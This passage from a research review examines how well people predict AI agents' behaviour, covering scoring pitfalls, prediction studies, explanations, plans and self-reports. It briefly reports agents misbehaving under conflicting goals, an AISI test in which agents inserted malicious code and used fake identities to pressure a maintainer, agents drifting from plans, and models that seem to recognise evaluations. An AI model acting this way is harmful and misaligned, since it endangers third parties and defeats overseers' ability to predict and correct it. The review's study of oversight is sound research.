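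If these results came from 100 independent cases, the 95% margin of error on the accuracy would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{100}} \approx 0.085$$

or about 8.5 points either way. The true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 66.5% to 83.5%, which means the overseer may have made as little as 22% or as much as 78% of the possible gain. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 800 cases.

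The ratio is useless when forecasts can hardly improve on the base rate. If the agent asked 60% of the time in every situation, the best possible forecast would be 60% every time. An overseer who made that forecast would have 60% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.24, and would look no better than someone who had never studied the agent.

### How tests go wrong

The choice of cases can determine the result. If a researcher in the worked example picked only situations where the agent always asks, an overseer who always said "it will ask" would get a perfect score. Sarter and Woods did the opposite and concentrated on known trouble spots. A random sample of real tasks can give an overall rate of correct predictions, and researchers can add a set of difficult cases as long as they report the two results separately.

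Brier scores are also hard to compare across different sets of cases. In simulations of medical forecasts, Hoessly added 10 percentage points to every true probability for one group of patients, and these forecasts typically scored 0.064. Forecasts that gave the exact true probabilities for another group scored a worse 0.168, because that group's outcomes were harder to predict. Likewise, the overseer of a very consistent agent can get a much better Brier score than the overseer of an erratic one, despite understanding their own agent less well.

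Harmful actions are often so rare that average accuracy mostly reflects how well a person predicts routine ones. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps, and ten of them delete something important. An overseer who never expects a harmful deletion is 99% accurate. A more watchful overseer expects seven of the ten but also wrongly expects a harmful deletion at 50 harmless steps. This overseer is far more useful but scores only 94.7%.

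The remedy is to report the two kinds of error separately. In their nuclear control room study, Collier and Follesø classed each answer as a hit, a miss, a false alarm or a correct rejection, but then combined these into a single sensitivity score. In the example, the watchful overseer anticipated seven of the ten harmful deletions and raised a false alarm at about 5% of the other steps. With so few deletions, that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. To narrow that range, researchers can include more harmful actions in the test than would occur naturally, but they should then give those actions less weight in any overall score and avoid teaching overseers to expect harmful actions that often.

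Many answers from one person give less information than the same number from different people, because some people are better at the task than others. If 20 people answer 50 questions each and their accuracy is 75%, treating the 1,000 answers as independent gives a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 answers carry only as much information as about 170 independent ones, and the margin is about 6.5 points. Questions about steps from the same run cause a similar problem, because an overseer who misunderstands the agent's plan will get several of them wrong.

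Popowski and colleagues allowed for differences between people by giving each participant their own starting level in the statistical analysis, but they did not do the same for the 25 algorithms. Their margins therefore apply more to predictions about those algorithms than to predictions about algorithms in general.

Participants can also learn about the agent during the test if they are told whether each answer was right. Their later answers then reflect this feedback as well as what they knew at the start, which is why Popowski and colleagues gave feedback only in the practice phase. Pausing a run also gives feedback, because the overseer sees what the agent does as soon as the run resumes. Researchers can avoid this by ending the run at the pause and starting a different one. To measure how quickly people learn, they can keep the feedback and report how accuracy changes.

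People may also score well without knowing anything about the agent, by asking themselves what they would do in its place. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* suggests that some of its language models predicted their partners this way. The method works when the agent behaves like the predictor, but fails in the cases that matter most to an overseer, where the agent does something the overseer would never have done. To check for this, researchers can ask overseers what they would do themselves and score those answers as if they were predictions of the agent's behaviour.

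Some researchers save time and money by using a language model in place of the human predictor. Hong and Roth used GPT-5-mini for this and repeated part of the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. The two models sometimes made different predictions but broadly agreed on which kinds of explanation helped most. People may not benefit from the same explanations, because a language model can read a long log without getting tired and may resemble the system it is predicting more closely than a person does.

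Comparing people with models is only fair if both have the same information. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, people saw three earlier runs of the agent that the language models did not, because the models could not take in that much text. The paper defends the comparison by arguing that language models have already seen many similar programs in training, but nobody knows how many runs that training makes up for.

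A language model's score is still a useful estimate of how much the available information reveals about the agent. If a model can predict the agent's deletions from its log and the overseer cannot, the log contains the necessary clues and the overseer is missing them. Measuring how well overseers predict the agent, however, requires testing people.

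## How well do people predict AI systems?

People predict some AI systems fairly well and others barely better than chance. They tend to succeed when a system does what they would have done, and to fail when it reaches its goal in an unfamiliar way. Most of the evidence comes from games and small ranking programs, and very little from the language-model agents that people now oversee.

### Guessing whether a landing will succeed

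Kandul and colleagues compared how well people predict an AI pilot and a human pilot in a video game about landing a spacecraft. The 119 participants, all students, first played 30 rounds themselves, firing the spacecraft's engines to land it between two flags. They landed successfully 10.5% of the time on average, and most never succeeded.

They then watched recordings of 20 landings by a neural network, which had learned the game through trial and error, and 20 by a human player. Each recording stopped between 50% and 75% of the way through, and participants guessed whether the landing would succeed. Correct guesses could earn them money, but they got no feedback between landings. The researchers made sure that both pilots had a 60% success rate in the recordings. Only some participants knew which pilot was flying.

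| Share of correct guesses | AI's successes | AI's failures | Human's successes | Human's failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who knew who was flying | 61.6% | 54.2% | 69.8% | 65.9% |
| Participants who did not know | 58.6% | 57.5% | 65.6% | 66.2% |

For the participants who knew who was flying, this works out to about 59% correct for the AI and 68% for the human. Someone who always answered "success" would have been right 60% of the time, so these participants did no better on the AI than a person who knew only its success rate. But they did not know that rate, and the recordings helped them a little. They expected success in 61.6% of the AI's successful landings and 45.8% of its failed ones, a difference of about 16 percentage points. For the human pilot, the difference was about 36 points.

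Human pilots often tried to steady the craft over the centre and then come down between the flags, while the AI tended to fly outside the flags first and then slide along the ground into the space between them. Halfway through, the AI's landing may well look like a failure to someone who has just spent 30 rounds trying to come straight down.

Kandul and colleagues attribute the gap to this difference in technique. Participants who did not know who was flying also did worse on the AI, so the label "AI" cannot have caused the gap. But the experiment tested only one AI, and a person who had learned to slide the craft in might have been just as hard to predict. Some of the gap could also come from the landings. If a slide can still succeed or fail in its last seconds, even a perfect observer could not know the outcome halfway through. Kandul and colleagues did not estimate the best score an observer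 could achieve for each pilot, which would have shown whether this contributed to the gap.

The same people predicted the human pilot's landings more accurately under the same conditions, so their 59% score on the AI doesn't only reflect the difficulty of judging a landing from its first half. Kandul and colleagues also propose human predictability as a benchmark for deciding whether an AI is predictable enough to control, because researchers have not agreed on any other.

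Participants did not notice that the AI was harder to predict. When they estimated how many guesses out of every 20 they had got right, they gave about the same number for both pilots. Their estimates for the AI were close to their actual scores, so they were not generally overconfident. But an overseer who thinks an AI is as easy to predict as a colleague has no reason to watch it more closely.

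Participants who landed more often when playing the game themselves were no better at predicting either pilot, though they thought they were. Their estimates of their own prediction scores were about 2 points higher for each extra 10 percentage points of landing success. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* similarly reports that when language models worked in pairs, the models that were best at the task were not necessarily the best at predicting their partner. An experienced programmer may therefore have no advantage in predicting what a coding agent will do, particularly one that works in an unusual way.

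### Predicting a game agent's next move

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested how well people could predict an AI agent's actions. They built a simple strategy game and trained the agent on 30,000 rounds of it. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to attack one of four objects on a map, some enemies and some friendly. The 124 participants, students with no background in AI, studied each map, predicted the target and then saw what the agent did. Random guessing would be right a quarter of the time. Some participants also saw explanations of the agent's earlier choices, while a control group saw none.

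Accuracy varied widely across the 14 decisions. For four of them, at least 75% of the control group predicted correctly. For two others, no group did better than random guessing. Both times, the agent faced several similar enemies and attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest. For another decision, 77% of all participants were wrong. They expected the agent to attack an enemy tank, either because the tank was weak or because it threatened friendly units, but the agent attacked an enemy elsewhere.

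Once trained, the agent always took the action it estimated would score highest, so none of this was due to randomness, and someone who could see those estimates could have predicted every move. Participants went wrong when they assumed the agent would use tactics that made sense to them, such as finishing off the weakest enemy or defending a friend. They were good at predicting the obvious moves and very bad at predicting some of the others, a difference that an average over the 14 decisions would hide.

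Participants showed no sign of improving over the 14 predictions, even though they saw the right answer each time. This is only weak evidence that people cannot learn to predict such an agent, because the decisions differed so much in difficulty that modest learning would have been hard to detect. Anderson and colleagues also acknowledge that 14 predictions may have been too few.

Simpler agents allow a fairer test of learning from observation. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* compared people's predictions of scripted agents with those of a program called ROTE. Each agent followed one of ten routines on a grid, such as patrolling the walls clockwise or carrying a green block to a corner, and had six possible actions at each step. ROTE uses a language model to write many small programs that could explain the agent's moves so far. It then gives more weight to the programs that best fit those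 moves and runs the most likely ones forward to predict what the agent will do.

ROTE and the human participants did not differ significantly in accuracy when predicting the scripted agents, though this does not prove that they were equally accurate. People generally did better when the behaviour had a goal, such as moving blocks to a particular place, and ROTE did better when the movement was repetitive. This distinction does not explain all the differences between tasks, but it fits the results from the strategy game. People look for a purpose and predict what would serve it, which works as long as they identify the agent's purpose correctly and would pursue it in the same way as the agent.

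### Working out a system's rule

Popowski and colleagues tried to say in advance which systems people will be able to predict. They proposed that people can predict an algorithm accurately if, and only if, it meets three conditions:

- It is *available*, meaning that the concept behind it comes readily to mind. Someone looking at a ranked social media feed will soon think of likes, but probably not of commas.
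- It is *compact*, meaning that its behaviour forms a single idea. An algorithm can use several measurements and still be compact if people think of them as one thing, such as "engagement".
- It is *aligned*, meaning that a person who applies the concept gets the same result as the algorithm. (This has nothing to do with whether an AI system shares human values.)

They tested this with the 25 ranking algorithms, including at least two for every combination of conditions met and failed. Each participant made ten practice predictions and then 30 that counted. Some of the algorithms were:

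| The algorithm ranked posts by | Condition it failed |
|---|---|
| Number of likes | None |
| Writing quality, as scored by a large language model | None |
| Commas as a share of all punctuation | Available |
| Writing quality, but in reverse order for posts on one side of the median number of likes | Compact |
| Number of likes, with some posts swapped at random | Aligned |

Participants were right 85% of the time on average when an algorithm met all three conditions, and 54% when it failed at least one. Random guessing would give 50%. Participants did better on even the hardest of the five algorithms that met every condition (79.6%) than on the easiest of the other 20 (61.6%).

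The amount of computation an algorithm used made little difference to how well participants predicted it. They could predict a language model's judgement of writing quality, which involves a huge number of calculations, because they had a similar idea of good writing. They did badly with an algorithm that counted words like "I" and "we", because hardly anyone thought of counting them.

Most of the difficulty was in finding the rule. Participants who described it exactly predicted correctly 97.5% of the time, compared with 55% for those whose description was completely wrong. But only 133 of the 1,250 described the rule exactly or nearly so. Many of the others assumed the algorithm used whatever was most visible. Among participants whose algorithm ignored likes, replies and views, 44% thought it used them.

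### Are the three conditions necessary and sufficient?

The claim that the conditions are sufficient is partly true by definition. If someone has thought of the right concept, can hold it in mind and gets the same results from it as the algorithm does, their predictions will be right. The claim is interesting only if researchers can tell beforehand which algorithms will meet the conditions. Popowski and colleagues sorted their algorithms in advance, and all five that they expected to be predictable turned out to be predictable.

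Five is a small number, however, and the sorting depended on the researchers' own judgement. They decided, for example, that a program for detecting "caring" posts made too many mistakes to count as aligned. The test was also fairly easy, because each question paired a post from the top eighth of the ranking with one from the bottom eighth. Participants would probably have scored below 85% on posts that the algorithm ranked near each other.

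The evidence that all three conditions are necessary is weaker. The participants who scored well with a wrong description showed that people can predict an algorithm using something that only correlates with its rule. One participant had to predict an algorithm that subtracted 20 times the retweets from the likes and divided the result by the views. She chose the post with fewer words and was right 87% of the time.

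An earlier version of the experiment partly contradicted the theory for the same reason. Participants did clearly better than chance at predicting an algorithm that divided likes by views, although the researchers had classed it as not compact. Popowski and colleagues found that many participants were relying on other features of the posts. In a follow-up, they chose posts in which those features no longer indicated the answer, and accuracy fell. They left this algorithm out of the main experiment, partly because of these correlations and partly because it was unclear whether two features combined count as one idea or two.

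This explanation is reasonable, and the researchers report it openly, but it narrows the claim. The conditions are necessary only when no easier clue happens to give the same answers, and nobody removes such clues outside an experiment.

Some of the low scores are also weak evidence of how well people predict algorithms. Five of the algorithms failed the alignment condition because the researchers had randomly swapped some posts in the ranking. Nobody could have predicted those swaps, so the best achievable score was lower for these algorithms.

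Meeting only one or two of the conditions may still help people predict an algorithm. Only the combination of all three had a significant effect, but each combination was tested with just two to five algorithms, so a single condition could have raised accuracy by ten percentage points without reaching significance. The gap between 61.6% and 79.6% is also probably wide partly because the study used clear-cut cases. Popowski and colleagues describe some of their algorithms as "quite contrived" and say that real ones will often meet the conditions to some degree.

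The three conditions are more useful for explaining why someone mispredicts a system. Suppose the developer in the clean-up task has worked out that the coding agent deletes unused files. This concept is familiar and simple, but the developer could still wrongly expect the agent to keep the old configuration file, because only the developer knows the file is in use. The developer and the agent apply the same concept with different information, so the alignment condition fails.

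### Judging a language model from its past answers

Overseers often have to judge what a system can do from a few examples. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people do this with the language models of the time. They collected 18,972 judgements covering 79 kinds of task, from arithmetic to law. Each respondent estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate.

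For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change respondents' predictions of whether it would get the other right. They revised their predictions more often after seeing a wrong answer than a right one. For example, if a model got an easy question wrong, they tended to doubt it on hard ones too, but a right answer to an easy question changed their predictions little.

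A stronger model can do worse than a weaker one if people give it the wrong work. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. The second model does at least as well as the first on every question. But a user who sees it solve multivariable problems will probably trust it with single-variable ones, which it gets wrong, while a user of the first model soon learns to give it only arithmetic.

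To look for this effect in real models, they scored people's expectations against the models' answers. If *b* is the person's belief that the model will answer correctly, and *y* is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, the score for one question is

$$y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

The number α sets how much a wrong answer counts relative to a right one. An α of 1 suits a person who will use the model whenever they are at least 50% sure it is right, and an α of 99 suits one who needs to be 99% sure. Dividing the total by its highest possible value gives a score between 0 and 1.

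At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 scored highest of eight models, at 0.569. At the 99% threshold it scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored highest, at 0.392. Vafa and colleagues concluded that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

That reversal is very small. With α at 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much people trusted the answers that turned out to be wrong. The two scores imply that people thought a wrong answer from either model had a little over a 60% chance of being right, with a gap between the models of perhaps two percentage points. These beliefs were also estimates, because nobody judged GPT-4 or Alpaca by name. A program trained on the survey estimated what people would have believed about each pair of questions. All eight models are long out of date, so the lasting contribution is the method and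 the argument that a model's usefulness depends on whether people can tell where it will fail.

### Forecasting which coding agent will do best

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) tested people's predictions about current coding agents. Its system replays a recorded coding session with a different agent, while a language model plays the user. Sixteen people who use coding agents each provided one of their own sessions and predicted how three agents would rank on it. They then read the replays and ranked them without knowing which agent had produced each one.

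Fourteen of the 16 participants ranked the agents differently from their own forecast, and ten changed their first choice. There are six ways to rank three agents, so random forecasts would have produced a different ranking for about 13 participants and a different first choice for about 11, assuming no ties. The participants therefore did about as well as random guessing. But with so few people, the true share of correctly forecast rankings could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 38%, so they may have had some real ability.

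On average, participants underestimated the smaller models, ranking them higher after reading the replays than they had predicted. Twelve of the 16 said they had learned that a smaller, cheaper model was enough for their session. They seem to have based their predictions on a model's size or reputation, much as the people studying social media feeds relied on likes.

The rankings also depended partly on taste, so participants had to predict both what the agents would do and how much they themselves would like it. Each replay lasted at most three turns, and the simulated user did not always behave like the real one. Participants marked 49% of its messages as sounding like them and 13% as not like them. Running the same agents again might also have changed some rankings.

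### Who has tested people on current agents?

None of these experiments had people predict the next action of a current language-model agent, and published studies of how well overseers do this are very hard to find. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* included language-model agents doing chores in a simulated house, but only programs predicted their behaviour. Kim and colleagues used real coding agents and real users, but asked only for a ranking.

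Researchers have done more work on the reverse problem, where a program predicts what a person will do. *COGENT* (2026) describes a simulated computer user that predicted real users' exact next action 59.8% of the time and the type of action 84.1% of the time. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026), a model's most confident predictions matched what users did next 26% of the time. The two papers' results are not comparable because their tasks and standards for a match differ.

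The same design would work the other way round, since coding agents already keep logs against which a researcher could check a developer's predictions.

Without such tests, it is hard to know how far the older results apply. A coding agent may be easier to predict than the lunar-lander AI, because language models learn from human writing and so may act more like people. But participants in these experiments chose between two outcomes, two posts, four targets or six moves, whereas a coding agent can run almost any command.

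## Do explanations and stated plans help people predict an agent?

Besides watching a language-model agent, an overseer can ask it to explain an action, write a plan or say what it would do. This text is easy to obtain and read, but it helps people predict the agent only if it matches what the agent does.

### Making the same prediction twice

An explanation can sound convincing without helping anyone predict the model. Researchers check for this with the two-phase test of counterfactual simulatability. An observer predicts the model's answer to a changed version of a question, reads the model's explanation of its original answer, and then predicts the same answer again. The researchers attribute any improvement to the explanation.

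Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, give an example in which someone asks a model whether dolphins swim, and it answers "yes", explaining that all aquatic animals swim. An observer then has to predict the model's answer about starfish. An observer who knows that starfish crawl might first predict "no", then switch to "yes" after reading the explanation. If the model answers "no", its explanation has turned a correct prediction into a wrong one, even though the model was right about dolphins. If it had explained that dolphins swim by using their tails, the observer would have had no reason to switch.

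Observers are often right without any help, so their first prediction is needed as a baseline. If an observer correctly predicts 60 answers out of 100 without explanations and 70 with them, the gain is 10 percentage points. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) also divide the gain by the room for improvement. Here that is 40 points, so the normalised gain is 10/40, or 25%. This is the completeness ratio with perfect accuracy as the best achievable score.

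Limpijankit and colleagues adapted the test to open-ended writing, where an observer can't predict the exact words. GPT-4 Turbo wrote news summaries and medical advice, and explained each one. Student annotators checked how many points from an explanation also appeared in the model's response to a similar case. For news summaries, 81% to 89% of the points did, compared with 51% to 59% for medical advice. Medical advice is probably harder to anticipate because one extra detail, such as a caffeine supplement, can change it completely.

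However, nobody in this study made a prediction before seeing the explanation, and most people would expect a news summary to mention the main event anyway. The percentages therefore show how well the model's later writing matched its explanations, but they don't show how much the explanations would help a reader predict that writing.

### People became more confident but hardly more accurate

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran the full two-phase experiment with 28 volunteers. GPT-4 had answered 50 yes-or-no questions that required some general knowledge, like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" For each question, participants saw GPT-4's answer, predicted how it would answer altered versions, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

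With explanations, people's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. The margin of error on that difference is roughly 5 points, so the explanations may have had no effect on accuracy. Their average confidence still rose from 3.21 to 4.38. The paper's abstract describes the improvement in accuracy as consistent for both people and language models, which makes the human result sound stronger than it is.

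Participants did worst when the new question changed an assumption behind the old one, such as by replacing the king of France with a president. They predicted 36% of these answers correctly without explanations and 40% with them, both below the 50% expected from random guessing. Their written comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a rule participants could apply to the new question, but often left out the condition that had changed. Some explanations were also distracting. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, which led a participant to expect the model to call police work dangerous.

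The rise in confidence may matter more to an overseer than the small gain in accuracy. A developer who has read a coding agent's explanation may feel able to skip a check, even though they are hardly any better at predicting what the agent will do.

### Why the results with language models conflict

Most researchers use language models as the observers. Hong and Roth repeated their January experiment with two models, one weaker than the other. Mayne and colleagues used five to predict the yes-or-no judgements of 18 models, including some of the five. The judgements covered seven areas, including heart disease, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. The changed input was usually another real case that differed in one or two details, such as a patient's age.

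Hong and Roth's June comparison of explanation types used questions about Wikipedia passages. They tested two kinds of text that the model wrote, its step-by-step reasoning and a short justification written after the answer. They also tested statements of which sentence or words in the passage had most influenced the answer, according to a separate program.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) started with examples of odd model behaviour, mostly from real conversations. When explaining the function randomNum(max, min), for example, the model Gemma gave the wrong range of results in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30. The observers had to judge whether an edit like this would change the behaviour.

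| Study | Explanation | Effect on the predictions of language models |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and Roth, January | Reasoning or later justification | About +30 points for the weaker model, +15 for the stronger |
| Mayne and colleagues | The model's own explanation | +3.8 to +10.8 points |
| Hong and Roth, June | Step-by-step reasoning | +18 to +24 points |
| | Later justification | +3 to +4.5 points |
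| | Most influential sentence | +10 to +17 points |
| | Most influential word | About zero |
| Karvonen and colleagues | The model's own explanation | None |
| | Explanation from a model trained to explain itself | Helped weak predictors, hurt strong ones |

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in how strong the predictors are. A weak predictor makes more mistakes, so an explanation can correct more of them. A strong predictor can work out much of what a good explanation would add, and a bad explanation may mislead it. The trained models in the August study by Karvonen and colleagues tended to give confident, specific explanations that were often wrong, which is probably why strong predictors did better without them.

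The tasks also differ in how surprising the behaviour was, which Karvonen and colleagues suggest may explain why their result differs from that of Mayne and colleagues. A model that judges patients' records probably does use the symptoms it mentions, but odd behaviour often has a cause that the model leaves out. One model always picked the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* from a list of 14 shows, and in its reasoning it attributed this to the show being a hit. But the show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 attempts. Someone relying on the reasoning would have expected the model to pick the show wherever it appeared.

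Misleading explanations also occurred in the more routine tasks. Mayne and colleagues found that between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, left all five predictors with the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Normalised gain averaged only 6% on moral dilemmas, compared with 43% on diabetes.

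Overseers most need help predicting surprising behaviour, because they can often predict the rest unaided. In the clean-up task, a coding agent might explain that it deletes files that nothing refers to, which would help the developer predict ordinary deletions. But if the agent had actually deleted the configuration file because its name contained "old", the explanation would not help the developer predict that the agent might delete other files with "old" in their names.

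### How much of the gain comes from self-knowledge?

A model's explanation may help people predict its behaviour because it contains useful information about the task, even if it reveals nothing specific to the model. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. Between 88% and 95% of the normalised gain remained, depending on the model family. The models' own explanations were slightly better, which suggests some self-knowledge, but most of the benefit came from information that another capable model could supply.

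The June comparison gave a similar result. Reasoning written by the model Llama improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24 points and predictions of other models' answers by about 18. In one successful case, the follow-up question was when the "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded. The reasoning shown to the predictor already included the fact that the passage mentioned only a Western one, so the predictor could take the answer straight from the reasoning. Some of the large gain from step-by-step reasoning may therefore come from leaked answers, although Hong and Roth argue this is unlikely to explain all of it.

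Having a language model rewrite the program's evidence about influential parts of the passage as a smooth sentence produced a gain of only about 2 points, much less than quoting the most influential sentence in a fixed template.

Some of the remaining errors occur because the models behave inconsistently. Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly to estimate how well a perfect predictor could do. For Qwen3-32B, a perfect predictor would have a normalised gain of 78%. The explanations achieved 36%, a little under half of what was possible. For Gemma 3 27B, they achieved about 38% of the possible improvement. Better explanations could therefore make both models considerably easier to predict.

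Tools for looking inside a model, a possible way around its unreliable explanations, did not improve on the best predictions made without them in one study. Karvonen and colleagues gave predictors three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled features. The best predictor without tools ranked a true claim about an edit above a false one about 82% of the time, and none of the tools raised that figure. The researchers also checked one tool's output for statements that the edited detail caused the behaviour, and found them for only 3 of 479 edits that had changed the behaviour. The tools have helped in earlier tests where researchers had trained a hidden quirk into a model, but such quirks may be easier to spot because they bring in ideas that appear nowhere in the conversation.

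People may not benefit from explanations as much as language models do. In the January experiment, the model judge agreed with people's predictions only about 60% of the time on questions with two possible answers. The model judges could also decline to predict, so part of their improvement may come from answering more often. The 2-point gain in the January study is the only one of these gains measured in people.

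### When the agent shows its plan first

A plan should be more useful than an explanation, since it describes actions the agent has not yet taken. Many coding agents can show a plan before they start, and some developers rely on it heavily. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, researchers at Microsoft interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The paper cites five who treated the plan as a faithful stand-in for the agent's work. One read the plan and objected to anything that looked wrong, but otherwise said, "I don't care what it does in between." Another had found checking every step too slow, and now wrote detailed specifications and task lists for the agent to follow.

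Developers often draft these plans with the agent, correcting its approach or supplying code. They may therefore know what the agent will do partly because they chose it. This gives plans an advantage over explanations, as long as the agent follows the plan.

The interviews also give reasons to doubt that an agent will always follow the plan. The developer who wrote detailed specifications had seen agents make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and choose something else. Another noticed that after 30 minutes to an hour an agent would start doing things nobody had asked for. Most participants never made a point of reading an agent's reasoning while it worked, so they could easily miss a departure from the plan until the end.

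These developers mostly gave agents small tasks, which leave less room for an agent to depart from its plan. Twelve of the 17 also worked at the same company as the researchers. The interviews show that some skilled users trust plans, but not how common this is or how often that trust is misplaced.

*From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) studied how well a coding agent followed plans in 21,120 runs on software problems, using four language models and eight variations of a plan. Periodically reminding the agent of the plan could reduce violations and improve its success rate. This fits the developers' complaint that agents forget earlier decisions, and suggests that an overseer should trust a plan less as a run goes on.

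The agents performed worse with a poor plan than with no plan, so they must have followed their plans to some extent. But the researchers supplied these plans. An agent might follow its own plan more closely, because that plan is more likely to match habits the agent learned in training, or less closely, if it wrote the plan mainly to satisfy the user.

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), an evaluator compares an agent's declared plan with a record of its run and judges whether the agent completed each step. The score does not depend on how good the plan was or whether the task succeeded, and the agent may revise its plan for a valid reason. Extra actions count as departures from the plan only if they replace a planned step or prevent the agent from completing one.

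These rules make sense for testing whether agents do what they propose, but they leave out much of what surprises overseers. Suppose the agent in the clean-up task plans to find unused code, remove it and run the tests. If it does all this and also deletes the old configuration file, it could get full marks for completing every step, even though the deletion would surprise the developer. To measure how useful a plan is for prediction, a researcher would also need to count the important actions that the plan gave the developer no reason to expect.

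A vague plan can cause the same surprise even when the agent follows it. If the plan includes "remove unused files", the developer may not realise that the agent counts the configuration file as unused and will delete it. A researcher could measure both problems with the two-phase experiment by asking developers, before and after they read the plan, what the agent will do to particular files.

### Asking the agent what it would do

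The simplest approach is to describe a situation and ask the agent how it would behave. An overseer can also ask whether an action would be wrong, but an agent can call an action wrong without predicting that it won't take it. If a developer asks whether it would be wrong to delete a file without checking and the agent says "yes", the developer will probably expect the agent to check, even though it hasn't said it would.

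A model that shows good judgement on a test may still misbehave during a task. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a 2025 experiment by Lynch and colleagues, who gave models from several developers control of email accounts in a fictional company. The models scored well on ordinary tests of safety and judgement, and misbehaved only once they could act on their own and had conflicting goals. A question usually leaves out the pressures that build up during a task, so it may not reveal the behaviour an overseer is worried about.

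An overseer also has to think of the right situation to ask about. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a routine cybersecurity evaluation with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and found that some agents had been acting against real people and organisations (AISI, 2026). Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, reports that agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The models involved were Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. Few overseers would think to ask an agent beforehand whether it would do these things.

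An agent can also fail to use what it knows. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied agents moving through simple grid worlds described in text. They estimated an agent's beliefs from its reports and its internal activity. These sources often gave more reliable information about the situation, and about which actions were worth taking, than the agent's behaviour did. The agent's preference for one action also sharpened around a particular point in its reasoning. If larger agents work the same way, an overseer who asks about an agent's plan before that point may get an answer before the agent has settled on what to do. The researchers caution that their measurements do not by themselves identify the cause of each failure.

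Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, studied a different kind of self-report. They paired 800 agents, which all ran the same Llama model but had different attitudes to risk, in a game where venturing further out brought larger rewards and more danger from a predator. The average of the two agents' choices decided the outcome, and each agent then divided the credit or blame between itself and its partner. Human players who give more weight to their partner's interests tend to divide credit and blame in a less self-serving way. This link was weaker among the agents, and it disappeared once the researchers controlled for how far apart the partners' choices were.

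Okada and colleagues conclude that overseers should be wary of relying on agents' self-reports. Their experiment is only indirect evidence for this, because the agents judged responsibility after each round and were not asked to predict their own choices. Even among people the correlation was only 0.25, so knowing who someone thought deserved the credit would be little help in predicting how much that person would compromise.

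Karvonen and colleagues came closer to asking models for a forecast. In one test, a user described a moral dispute and gave an opinion about who was in the wrong. After the model answered, the researchers asked whether it would have answered differently without the user's opinion. The small model Qwen3-8B essentially always said yes, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B essentially always said no, so neither model's replies showed whether the opinion had made a difference in a particular case.

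The researchers then trained both models on tens of thousands of questions about how edits to a prompt had changed their behaviour. After this training, Qwen3-8B answered yes in 82% of cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of cases where it had not. The larger model improved much less on this test, answering yes in only 11% of cases where the opinion had mattered. On questions about other odd behaviour, both trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had no special training and only read the same conversation.

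The training did not seem to give the models any special insight into their own behaviour. A different model trained on the same records of a model's behaviour predicted that behaviour just as well. An overseer with good records of an agent's past runs might therefore learn as much by giving them to another model as by questioning the agent.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) concludes that what models say about themselves is, in the word used in its subtitle, "generic". A description that would fit most models does little to help people predict a particular one. The paper includes several ways to get a prediction. The researchers can ask the model which of two situations would make an action more likely, or show it the exact test question and ask what it would do. They can also have another model write 25 short scenarios, then run the model being tested through each one twice and count how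 often it takes the action.

The last method relies on a sample of the agent's behaviour instead of its description of itself. The developer in the clean-up task could similarly make a few disposable projects, each with an unreferenced configuration file, and let the agent clean them up. Such trials can also mislead if the agent behaves differently when a task looks like a test. Mayne and colleagues occasionally saw signs that a model recognised it was being evaluated, even in their simple yes-or-no tasks.

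## Can an agent be designed to be easier to predict, and at what cost?

Explanations, plans and trial runs help an overseer predict what an existing agent will do. A developer can also change the agent itself to make it easier to predict. Researchers in planning and robotics have studied this for about a decade. They usually treat predictability as something the agent gains by taking longer routes, adding steps or giving up some reward.

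Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, wrote this trade as a sum for the agent to minimise:

$$\text{cost}(\pi) + \alpha \cdot \text{dist}(\pi, \pi_H)$$

Here *π* is the agent's plan, *π* with the subscript *H* is the plan the person expects, and "dist" measures how different they are. The designer chooses α, the weight given to that difference. If α is zero, a robot that has to darken a room but has difficulty moving around might break the light bulbs because that takes the least effort.

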